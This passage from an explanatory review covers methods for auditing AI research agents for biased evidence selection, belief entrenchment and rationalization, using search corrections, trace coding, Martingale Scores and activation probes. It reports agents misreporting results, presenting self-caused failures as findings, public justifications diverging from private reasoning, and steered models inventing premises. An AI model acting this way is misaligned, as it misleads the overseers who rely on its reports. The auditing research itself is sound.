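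Finally, the auditor repeats the search, because a fair search can produce a one-sided sample by chance. If a model picks three studies at random from the evenly split pool, all three will favour the charge one time in 12. The probability that four separate runs would each do this is about 1 in 20,000. In the pool with nine favourable studies, a single random pick of three would be entirely favourable 70% of the time. Repeating the search can rule out chance, but the runs may all be one-sided for a reason other than the model's stance, such as a search engine that lists the favourable studies first.

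### Estimating the pool from a skewed search

Ten documents are easy to score, but with a much larger pool, an auditor may have scores only for the documents the model opened, which aren't a fair sample. In *Search Shapes Conclusions* (September 2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues proposed Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), a way to estimate the whole pool's average score from those documents.

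It resembles the weighting in an opinion poll. If a poll reaches too many pensioners, the pollster makes each pensioner's answer count for less. CESS gives less weight to documents that the agent was likely to select and more to those it was unlikely to select. It also predicts the score of every document before the search begins, so that the unopened ones contribute to the estimate. The documents the agent opens then correct the prediction:

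estimate = average prediction + (1 / *K*) × Σ (actual score − predicted score) / (*N* × *p* × *s*)

The sum covers the documents the agent opened. *N* is the number of documents in the pool and *K* is the maximum number of search rounds. For each opened document, *p* is the probability that the agent would select it in the round when it was opened, and *s* is the probability that the search would reach that round.

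Suppose an agent opens one of the ten congestion studies, and the prediction for every study is 0. The agent has a 16% chance of opening each favourable study and a 4% chance of opening each unfavourable one. It opens a favourable study 80% of the time, so the average score it reads is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, although the pool's average is 0. With the correction, a favourable study gives an estimate of 1 / (10 × 0.16) = 0.625, and an unfavourable one gives −1 / (10 × 0.04) = −2.5. Over many searches, these estimates average 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, the same as the pool's average.

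No single search gives the right answer, though, and −2.5 isn't a possible score. CESS therefore limits the result to between −1 and +1 and moves it partway back to the prediction. If it moves the result halfway, the two estimates become 0.31 and −0.5. Their long-run average is 0.15, so the estimates are slightly biased but much steadier.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent. They replaced its search tool with a fixed collection of documents on 36 debate topics, which let them log every selection probability. The agent researched each topic three times with supporting documents ranked first and three times with opposing ones first, for 216 searches. These are the results after two documents:

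| Estimate of the pool's average | Average error | Change when the ranking is reversed | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.573 | 0.585 | 49% |
| Prediction alone | 0.240 | 0 | 33% |
| CESS | 0.229 | 0.075 | 31% |

CESS cut the error by 60.1% and the sensitivity to ranking by 87.2% compared with averaging the documents read. But nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction, which had an error of 0.240 without using the search. Adding the documents and their selection probabilities reduced the error by only another 0.012.

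The documents contributed more on 200 questions from medical reviews, where the prediction alone had a larger error than the average of the documents read (0.257 against 0.174). CESS had the smallest error, 0.158, which was 9.2% lower than that of the documents read. In another debate test, with up to ten rounds of searches, a much simpler method moved the average of the documents read towards the typical average for other questions. It had a smaller error than CESS (0.243 against 0.310), but its estimates changed more when the ranking was reversed.

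### Why the correction does not reveal the cause

Xiao and colleagues prove that an auditor can't use CESS to find out why a search was skewed, for example by comparing the corrected estimates from two versions of an agent. If a method recovers the pool's average however the agent searches, then the expected difference between the estimates for any two ways of searching is zero. This is true even if one version reads mostly favourable studies and the other mostly unfavourable ones. A small difference between the corrected estimates therefore suggests that the correction worked, but doesn't show whether the two versions read similar documents.

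Measuring causes required changing the search itself. In 4,800 further runs on medical questions, either the agent or a random draw chose the documents, and either the agent or a fixed limit of ten rounds ended the search. When the runs were repeated, the effect of the agent's choices was fairly consistent (about 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfectly repeatable), but the effect of its stopping decisions was not (about 0.10). As the proof implies, differences between CESS estimates poorly predicted the measured effects of the agent's choices, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models.

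These experiments can show that a skew comes from the choice of documents, but the agent might choose badly because of an early stance, the ranking of search results or the wording of its queries. Testing whether an early stance is the cause would require planting different stances and running the search again.

If researchers tend not to publish disappointing results, the pool itself leans towards favourable ones, and a report can match it perfectly and still be wrong. With equal weights, a small survey counts as much as a large trial, although an auditor can set weights for quality in advance. Averaging the studies' directions hides the amount of evidence, since three favourable studies and thirty both average +1.

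The correction also requires a logged probability for every selection, which rules out most commercial products and the open web. If the agent had no chance of reaching some documents, the correction can only give a range. Suppose the agent could never reach two of the five unfavourable congestion studies. The eight it could reach average (5 − 3) / 8 = 0.25. Depending on the results of the other two, the average for all ten could be from 0 to 0.4.

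### Reading the trace for ignored evidence

To see what a model did with the documents it read, the auditor needs the trace, which is the log of the model's written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Comparing sets of documents doesn't show this.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on three now fairly old models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B). The agents worked on problems in eight scientific areas, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out the layout of a hidden circuit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then coded a sample of the traces in two passes. It first labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, then linked related steps, for example to record that a result contradicted a hypothesis. Every label and link needed a supporting quotation,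 and software checked that the quotation appeared in the trace.

The researchers then searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. In 68% of traces, the agent gathered evidence but didn't use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent revised its beliefs in response to evidence against a hypothesis in only 26% of traces, and it tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in 7%. On 25 traces that people also coded, the model's coding matched theirs 95.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 92.6% of the time.

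The 68% is a share of traces, not of evidence. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine procedures, where many results probably need no response, and lowest, at 60%, in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. The 26% is hard to interpret too, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right may have nothing to revise. These figures are good evidence of careless reasoning, but a careless agent can overlook evidence for and against its conclusion equally.

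A coder could also check for bias by recording whether each result favoured or opposed the agent's hypothesis at the time. An agent that ignores 30% of each kind is careless, but one that ignores 10% of the favourable results and 50% of the opposing ones may well be protecting its hypothesis, provided the two sets are of similar quality.

The coding should also separate evidence the agent never mentions from objections it raises and then dismisses. For example, an agent that thinks the congestion charge works might find a report that traffic rose in neighbouring streets, write "This may be temporary," and conclude that the charge works. A search for ignored evidence might miss this problem because the agent mentioned the objection. The coder has to check what the agent did between raising the objection and reaching its conclusion. If it had checked the next year's traffic counts and found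 that they had fallen again, it could have had good reason to dismiss the objection in the same words.

### Checking the work behind the report

A trace can mislead if the agent's account of its work doesn't match the files it produced. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, collected 800 runs in which agents tried to take a research project from first idea to final report. Experts sorted the problems they found into 45 types, including reports of results that the agent's own code did not produce.

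Fei and colleagues compared two automated judges with the experts on 50 runs. One judge read only the transcript, in a single pass, and found 64% of the failures that the experts had marked. The other could also open the code, logs and data files and run code, and it found 81%. The second judge also followed a detailed checklist, so access to the files may not explain the whole improvement. Fei and colleagues are less confident in labels that depend on judging how well an agent reflected on its work than in labels backed by concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the report.

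Sometimes the evidence is real but exists only because the agent made a mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case from Epoch AI, a research group that tested models on tasks from its own work. For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A citation check would have found nothing wrong, because the runs did fail, so someone would have had to ask what else could have caused the failures.

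*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six recent models, none of which met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Keeping a first attempt leaves the first conclusion largely untested, but it isn't cherry-picking in itself, because the model may not have had any contrary results to leave out.

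An auditor can use the log to count how many analyses the agent ran. If it ran only one, the auditor can check whether a reasonable alternative would have changed the result. If it ran five and reported one, the other four belong in the candidate pool. An agent that reports only the analysis that favoured the congestion charge has cherry-picked from its own work, even if it read every published study fairly.

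### Private reasoning and public justification

Many models reason in a separate channel before they write the answer the user sees. If both texts are available, an auditor can check whether the reasons in the answer match those in the separate channel.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested nine models on 200 moral dilemmas that had no clear right answer. A judge model identified the main type of argument in each text, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule. In the eight models whose reasoning could be examined, the main type differed between the reasoning and the public justification on about 20% to 42% of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were the main type in about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how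 often the models reasoned mainly from consequences.

Some of these mismatches are probably noise, because one judge model did all the classifying and many moral arguments mix several types. Comparing the justifications from two separate runs would show how often the type changes anyway. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the available reasoning was a summary written by the provider's system, which may not match the original. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, so nobody outside OpenAI could compare it with the justification.

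The study also challenged the models with critical questions suited to each argument. The models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by less than 0.04 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this difference may come from the procedure, because a model had access to both texts when defending its reasoning but only to the justification when defending its justification. The result is still evidence against the idea that the public justification is simply a better-argued version of the private reasoning.

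If the answer uses a different type of argument from the reasoning, that doesn't prove the justification is dishonest, because a model may choose the reason that is easiest to explain briefly. Comparing the individual points is a better test for cherry-picking. Suppose the reasoning discusses six studies in favour of a congestion charge and four against it. An answer that keeps three of the six and two of the four has shortened the discussion fairly evenly, while one that keeps five of the six and none of the four has shortened it selectively. This test can't detect bias in the reasoning itself, because it only checks which of the points discussed there were left out of the answer.

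### One-sided evidence and requests for one side

A lopsided report may be fair if the evidence is lopsided too. If nine of ten good studies favour the charge, giving the tenth as much space as the other nine would mislead the reader. An auditor therefore can't judge whether a report is fair by counting the points for and against in the text, and has to compare it with the pool of available evidence.

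The user may also have asked for one side. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used debate questions such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", a leading question like those that Kim and Torr studied. In one debate, GPT-5's deep-research mode gave a one-sided answer in favour when the question was framed that way, and a one-sided answer against when the framing was reversed. The researchers call this sycophancy, but the model could equally have been following instructions. We would expect a model biased towards one conclusion to favour the same side under both framings.

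An auditor needs the original prompt, including any hidden instructions from the company that runs the product. They can then run the question again in neutral wording and in wording that favours each side. If the report's conclusion changes with the wording, its bias probably came from the request. If the report supports the accusation every time, even though the available evidence is balanced, the model or its search tool is a more likely source. If the user asked for advocacy, the report should be labelled as such so that other readers don't mistake it for a balanced review.

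## Measuring whether changes of belief favour the starting view

A model can mention every study on both sides and still move further towards its starting view as it reasons. To detect this, researchers record the model's belief on many questions before and after it reasons, and check whether the changes tend to favour the view it started with.

### Why a sound reasoner's changes average zero

A model that grows more confident in its first view on a single question may have found good support for it. Bayes' rule limits how often this should happen. Suppose a reasoner thinks the congestion charge has an 80% chance of working and is about to read a study. The study has a 75% chance of being favourable if the charge works and a 25% chance if it doesn't. The reasoner should expect a favourable study 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the time.

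| Result of the study | Chance | Belief afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 65% | 92.3% | +12.3 |
| Unfavourable | 35% | 57.1% | −22.9 |

The average change is 0.65 × 12.3 − 0.35 × 22.9 = 0. If the reasoner expected to be more confident after reading the study, it would already have a reason to be more confident now. Mathematicians call this the martingale property:

expected belief afterwards = belief now

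The reasoner above can predict that its confidence will probably rise, so it is slightly loose to say, as people often do, that a sound reasoner cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind. It cannot expect a rise on average, because the less likely fall would be larger. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) applies the same idea to forecasters who keep revising a forecast of one event. Their revisions should average zero and be uncorrelated with one another.

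### Turning the property into a score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line to a model's changes of belief over many questions:

change = *M* × starting belief + constant + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. The usual formula for such a slope is

*M* = covariance of change and starting belief / variance of starting belief

If the average change is zero at every starting belief, the covariance and *M* are both zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle, as they would if the model overreacted to new information.

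Suppose a model starts with these beliefs on four questions:

| Starting belief | Final belief | Change | Start minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.06 | −0.3 | 0.018 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.02 | −0.1 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.02 | +0.1 | 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | +0.06 | +0.3 | 0.018 |

The products add up to 0.04, and the squares of the numbers in the fourth column add up to 0.2. The slope is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2, so each belief ends 20% further from the average than it began.

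### Six models on forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He et al. calculated the score for six models that are now fairly old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models forecast real events, judged contested opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided from a paper's abstract and reviews whether a conference should accept it. Each model did each task three times, once with no special instructions, once when told to question its own opinion, and once when told to argue only for its existing belief. These combinations give 54 settings in which the models wrote a chain of thought.

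The score was positive in 51 of the 54 cases, and significantly so in 48. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. The effect can build up because each score covers a single reasoning step. At 0.037 per step, beliefs would be 44% further from the average after ten steps. Telling the models to question themselves made little difference overall.

He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for paper reviews, but their individual results average to that only if the three negative scores are counted as positive. With the signs kept, the average is 0.057. All three negative scores came from models told to argue only for their existing belief, where one would expect the most entrenchment.

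The way they measured belief may explain this. A separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the steps and gave a probability after each one. They told it to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including a starting belief for the blank step before the reasoning began, so the score describes how the reasoning changed a reader's belief. If the judge first thought a paper deserved acceptance and the model thought the opposite, a one-sided argument from the model would move the judge away from its own starting view and lower the score. The judge also received all the steps in one prompt, so its early ratings could reflect later steps. He and colleagues checked that other models and two people gave similar ratings to GPT-4o's, but agreement between readers does not show that their starting beliefs matched the model's.

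In forecasting, settings with higher Martingale Scores also had worse Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. With a chain of thought, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above 0.25. This is a correlation between settings, even after adjustment for the model, the prompt and the reasoning method, although He and colleagues describe it as causal. They found no such link for paper reviews.

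### How the score can mislead

A model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score of zero, because its change of belief is zero on every question. The martingale property is therefore not sufficient for Bayesian learning, though *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes it as a necessary condition.

Researchers should therefore also report how far the evidence moves the model. Igoe and colleagues did this by adding up the changes in log-odds as models read successive results about a biological hypothesis. After 16 results, Qwen3 without written reasoning had moved an average of 4.37 decibans towards the truth, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 2.7. Claude Opus 5 had moved 1.39, which multiplies them by about 1.4. Opus may have given the results too little weight or judged them to be weak, and the totals alone don't show which.

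A model that adds ten points to every belief also scores zero, because the constant in the equation absorbs the shift. Such a model is biased towards one answer, but not towards its starting view. Something similar can happen in practice. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), strong evidence that a patient was getting worse moved the models' estimates about 20 percentage points more than matched evidence of improvement did. With subtle evidence, part of the gap arose because estimates had more room to move in one direction than the other before reaching 0% or 100%, but with moderate and strong evidence, the gap remained after adjusting for this.

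The score can also be positive when there is no bias. In the four-question example, suppose the model believed 0.14, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.86 all along, but at first stated each belief cautiously, a sixth of the way towards 0.5. The numbers in the table and the slope of 0.2 would be the same. Starting beliefs that are actually underconfident have a similar effect. If the claims that a model calls 60% likely turn out to be true 80% of the time, good reasoning should usually raise its confidence in them. The martingale property guarantees that changes average zero over a set of real questions only if the starting beliefs are well calibrated.

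In forecasting, the link with accuracy is some evidence against the explanation that the models merely started too cautiously. If they had, forecasts should have been better in the settings where the models moved furthest towards the extremes, but they were worse. Contested opinions have no agreed answers to check against, so cautious starting views could explain more of the higher average of 0.103 there.

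Errors in measuring belief push the score the other way. If a judge happens to rate the starting belief too high, the starting belief looks higher than it was and the change that follows looks lower. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out the size of the effect when the errors are independent of one another:

measured slope = (true slope × belief variance − error variance) / (belief variance + error variance)

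The four starting beliefs in the example have a variance of 0.05. If the judge's errors have a variance of 0.005, or typically about 7 points, the true slope of 0.2 appears as (0.01 − 0.005) / 0.055, or about 0.09. A true slope of 0.1 would appear as 0, and a perfectly sound reasoner would score −0.09 and appear to overreact. Because this kind of error lowers the score, it cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and the true scores were, if anything, higher.

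Akke and colleagues' correction uses three successive readings of the belief. The corrected score is the covariance between the first reading and the change from the second to the third, divided by the covariance between the first and second readings. The error in the first reading is unrelated to the errors in the change, so this removes the distortion. On a simulated sound reasoner with noisy readings, the uncorrected score was −0.035 and the corrected one was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The correction fails if a judge repeats the same mistake at every step.

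They then used the corrected score on five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose batches of experiments, such as combinations of ingredients for a chemical reaction, saw the results and chose again. All of them overreacted to new data. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as after later ones. Overconfident starting beliefs could explain part of this pattern, because data tend to correct overconfidence.

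This is consistent with the earlier study, in which the models received no new evidence while reasoning. A model may become more confident in a view when it has only its own reasoning to draw on, but abandon the same view too quickly when it is given a few measurements.

### Single cases and comparisons between models

The score can't show whether a single answer is biased. A sound reasoner could easily raise its belief from 0.8 to 0.86, and only a pattern over many questions distinguishes it from an entrenched reasoner. Even that pattern doesn't identify which answers went wrong.

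Comparing two models is also risky, because measurement error distorts the slope more when starting beliefs are close together. A second model might have the same true slope of 0.2 and the same error variance of 0.005, but a belief variance of only 0.02 because it starts near 50% on most questions. Its measured slope would be (0.004 − 0.005) / 0.025 = −0.04. The first model, with a measured slope of 0.09, would look entrenched and the second would seem to overreact, although they are equally biased.

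The number of steps also matters, because if a model divides its reasoning into twice as many steps, each will contain about half as much of the total drift. He et al. found that DeepSeek-R1 was less prone to entrenchment than the other models, but a difference in how it divided its reasoning could account for some of that. A fairer comparison would give each model the same questions, measure the change in belief from the beginning to the end of the reasoning, and correct for error in each model's readings.

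### Updates for and against the current answer

Another test gives a model new information whose correct effect is known, and compares how the model responds when the information supports its current answer and when it opposes it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) did this with generated puzzles about invented objects, so that models could not rely on memory. For example, a model might be told that tools are generally made of titanium and that a Zibber is a tool, and answer "yes" when asked whether the Zibber is made of titanium. A later message might say that the Zibber is an exception. Software worked out the correct answer after every message.

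Sadhu and colleagues looked at turns where the model's previous answer was "yes". They compared its accuracy after a supporting update with its accuracy after an opposing one. These are some of the results for puzzles about general rules and exceptions:

| Model | Correct after support | Correct after opposition | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 67.0 |
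| GPT-5 mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 66.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0% | 86.8% | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8 |

They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended thinking, on this kind of puzzle and on puzzles about inherited properties. Of the 19 combinations of model and puzzle type they could test, 17 showed a significant gap in the direction of confirmation bias, though the 0.8-point gap in the last row is too small to matter.

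The large gaps have simpler explanations than confirmation bias. After a supporting update, the correct answer is still "yes", so a model gets it right by repeating itself. After an opposing update, it has to change its answer. A model that always says "yes", or always repeats its last answer, would therefore score 100% after supporting updates and 0% after opposing ones without weighing any evidence. The comparison leaves out turns where the model has said "no" and the update supports "yes". On those turns, a model that favours "yes" would readily change its answer, while one that repeats itself would not. To separate repetition from a biased reading of the evidence, the researcher would also need the model's probabilities, to see whether supporting updates raise the log-odds of "yes" more than equally strong opposing updates lower them.

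GPT-5 mini's results also suggest little lasting attachment to its first answer, although it was often wrong straight after an opposing update. Sadhu and colleagues looked at sequences in which the correct answer at the end differed from the one at the beginning. On the rule puzzles, GPT-5 mini kept its original answer to the end in only 2% of these sequences, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1.

After each answer, the models also had to classify the update as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect. GPT-5 mini correctly chose "weakened" for 95% of the opposing updates, but gave the correct answer about the conclusion only 20% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. These models seemed to identify the counter-evidence but keep the conclusion.

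The order of the two questions had a large effect on the labels. When Sadhu and colleagues asked six of the models about the update's effect before the main question, Gemma-4-31B's correct "weakened" labels fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80% to 41%. Many of the original labels apparently depended on the model having just answered the main question. The gap between supporting and opposing updates persisted, and grew in five of the six models. Gemma's mixture-of-experts model, which had shown no gap in the original order, now had one of 26 points. Sadhu and colleagues did not rerun GPT-5 mini or Llama-3.1-70B, which had the starkest mismatches, so it is unclear how much of those mismatches would remain.

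### Does more thinking reduce the bias?

Extended thinking cut Qwen3-32B's gap on the rule puzzles from 67 points to less than 1, and its gap on the inheritance puzzles from 30 to 7. *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, however, found no model whose bias reliably shrank with more thinking. It gave the reasoning models limits of up to 8,192 thinking tokens and repeated every prompt ten times.

Raising the token limit did not always produce more thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 tokens at the lowest limit above zero and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often exceeded the lowest limit. The study therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used. For most models this number covered only a narrow range, so the study can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

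Differences between the tasks probably explain more of the disagreement. In DERELAB, a model can derive the right answer by working through the rules and exceptions step by step, and written reasoning lets it do that. Extended thinking may have corrected mistakes in keeping track of the rules that had looked like a bias towards the first answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* used managerial decisions with no derivable answer, and measured how far an irrelevant detail shifted the choice. More logical steps may not help a model ignore such a detail.

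The models also showed little ordinary confirmation bias that thinking could have removed. On the items that tested for it, all seven models shifted on average in the opposite direction to people, but there were only five such items out of the study's 30, too few to establish this reliably. Anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls estimates towards it, was the only bias that clearly resembled the human kind, and thinking did not weaken it either.

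DERELAB gives a reason not to generalise from Qwen, since GPT-5 mini is also a reasoning model and had a gap of 67 points on the rule puzzles. A better test would give several models both kinds of task at several budgets and record how much each model wrote.

### Keeping a conclusion one judges unsupported

A model that labels an update as weakening its conclusion but keeps the conclusion may be showing epistemic akrasia rather than confirmation bias. Philosophers use this term for believing something while also believing that one's evidence does not justify it. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that epistemic akrasia can be either a mistake or a sign of competence.

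In Agolli's example of a mistake, an auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The agent correctly judges that the conclusion is unsupported but keeps it anyway.

In the other example, an agent finds a real security flaw in some software by sound reasoning. A reliable evaluator then warns, without identifying an error, that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts the warning and so judges its conclusion unjustified, but still keeps it. Keeping it could be more than luck if the process that determines which conclusions to keep responds to an internal signal of sound reasoning that the agent's self-assessment cannot use.

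Agolli illustrates this with 1,000 invented cases in which an agent receives such a warning and only 100 involve sound reasoning. Guided by its internal signal, the agent keeps 140 conclusions, but when it assesses itself, it judges 101 of them unjustified. Of those 101, 57 came from sound reasoning and 44 did not. The self-assessment is therefore wrong in most of the cases where it conflicts with the decision to keep a conclusion, even though it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases overall. Making the agent drop every conclusion it judged unjustified would do more harm than good here, but its judgments could still help in choosing which conclusions to check. Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown that a current model works this way.

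Neither example, as described, involves confirmation bias, because nothing in them depends on which conclusion the agent favoured at the start. A researcher could test for this bias by giving the auditing agent many ledgers in which the same faulty inference sometimes supports its early stance and sometimes contradicts it. Suppose the agent judges the inference unsupported every time. If it still keeps 50% of the resulting conclusions, whether or not they match its early stance, it is failing to act on its own criticism. If it keeps 80% of those that match and 20% of those that don't, it is also favouring its early stance.

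The DERELAB results may not show akrasia. Agolli points out that a model can produce a conclusion and a criticism of it just because it received two different prompts. To count as a belief, the conclusion should also guide the model's later reasoning and actions, and the criticism should affect what the model checks and how it reports its findings. DERELAB's labels changed so much with question order that many probably did not express a settled judgment.

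Agolli proposes a more demanding test. Changing the evaluator's track record should alter the model's judgment of its conclusion but not whether it keeps the conclusion, at least where the internal signal is strong. Changing the internal signal should do the reverse. If both predictions held, the model's conclusion and its criticism of that conclusion would rest on separate grounds, and inconsistent answering would not explain the conflict between them. Testing the second prediction requires researchers to intervene in the model's internal activity, because the signal does not appear in anything the model writes about its own reasoning.

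## Reading an early answer from the model's internal activity

Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can try to predict the final answer from these numbers before the model writes any reasoning, and they can alter the numbers to see whether the answer changes.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes thousands of numbers for every token. A pattern across many of these numbers may tend to appear when the model is going to say "the charge works", though no single number means that. Training a probe means finding such a pattern.

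Cox and colleagues used a very simple kind of probe. They gave each model 500 yes-or-no questions in prompts that ended "Let's think step by step:", and recorded the activations at the final colon, the last point before the reasoning. They then compared the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" with those it answered "no":

direction = average activations for "yes" − average activations for "no"

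On 500 new questions, the researchers measured how closely the activations pointed in this direction. A high score predicts that the model will answer "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct.

Probes are usually judged by their AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" question a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question. Suppose it gives three "yes" questions scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two "no" questions scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The "yes" question has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a model answers "no" 87% of the time, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 87% of the time but has an AUC of only 0.5.

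Even a high AUC can mislead, because the wording of the question may be enough to predict the model's answer. If a model usually says that congestion charges work in big cities, a probe could succeed just by detecting the names of big cities. Researchers can check for this by training a second classifier on the words of the question alone.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, compared a probe with a text classifier on Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, the probe had an AUC of 0.664 and the text classifier 0.631, a difference well within the margins of error. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976, though by then it may have been picking up the conclusion the model had just written. When they trained the model to decide immediately, a probe on the prompt reached 0.997, compared with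 0.621 for the text alone. The method could therefore detect an early decision in the version trained to make one, but it found little sign of one in the version that reasoned first.

On some tasks but not others, a model's activations predict correctness better than its text does. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) predicted whether a model's reasoning would succeed from its first step. The activations gave an AUC of 0.787, about 0.2 higher than the text of that step. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), simple features of the text were about as good as the activations at predicting correctness across questions.

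### Early answers in five small models

Cox et al. tested Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table compares the probes' scores with the average gain in accuracy when the models reasoned in writing:

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Average gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
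| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues think models rely more on written reasoning when they have no early answer. The differences between tasks broadly fit this view, but the differences between models on logical deduction do not. On that task, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest.

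A low AUC is also only weak evidence that a model has no early answer. When the researchers replaced Gemma 2 2B's reasoning with an ellipsis, the model changed its answer on only 1 of 50 logic questions it had originally got right. It could evidently reach those answers without the reasoning, even though the probe could barely predict its answers on this task. The probe reads the activations at one token, but the model can keep computing as it processes the next few tokens.

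The high scores also need careful interpretation, because the study had no baseline that was given only the question's wording. One question is whether a sentence about a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone contains an anachronism. After reading this sentence, a model may already represent the iPhone as out of place, and the probe can use that to predict the answer. The researchers found that the probe directions for the anachronism task were closest to words for general concepts, such as "impossible". They therefore think the probes detect concepts that determine the answer, rather than a separate signal that means "my answer is A".

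### Changing the answer by steering

A probe can predict an answer from a pattern that has no effect on it. To test for an effect, researchers use steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A negative strength pushes towards "no". A strong enough push in any direction can make the model answer at random, which would change about half of its yes-or-no answers. Cox et al. therefore repeated the experiment with random directions of the same length, at right angles to the probe's direction. Steering along the probe's direction always changed more answers. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because the random pushes affected them less.

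The models often wrote false statements to support the new answer. In one case, steering towards "yes" led a model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made the sentence it was judging seem plausible. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

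Examples like these, which look like skilled rationalization, were not the most common result. Another model, GPT-5 mini, sorted a random sample of 200 responses in which steering had produced a wrong answer. In 47, a false premise supported the answer, and in 40, the premises were true but did not support it. Another 108, more than half the sample, were incoherent, with both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. The labels are approximate, since 18.5% of them changed when GPT-5 mini sorted the same responses again.

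The steering may also have changed the choice of "yes" or "no" directly, because the researchers continued it until the model had finished its answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the answer. They argue that the invented premises show an effect on the reasoning as well, which seems right for those cases.

The effect was much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even there, steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did. The researchers suspect that reasoning models rely more on their chain of thought to reach an answer.

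Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success steering two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on decisions about whether to call a software tool. At the strongest settings, steering changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering was toward or away from calling the tool. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

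In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 responses from that benchmark in which steering had made Qwen call a tool. They classified 53 of these as inventing facts, settings or user intentions to justify the call.

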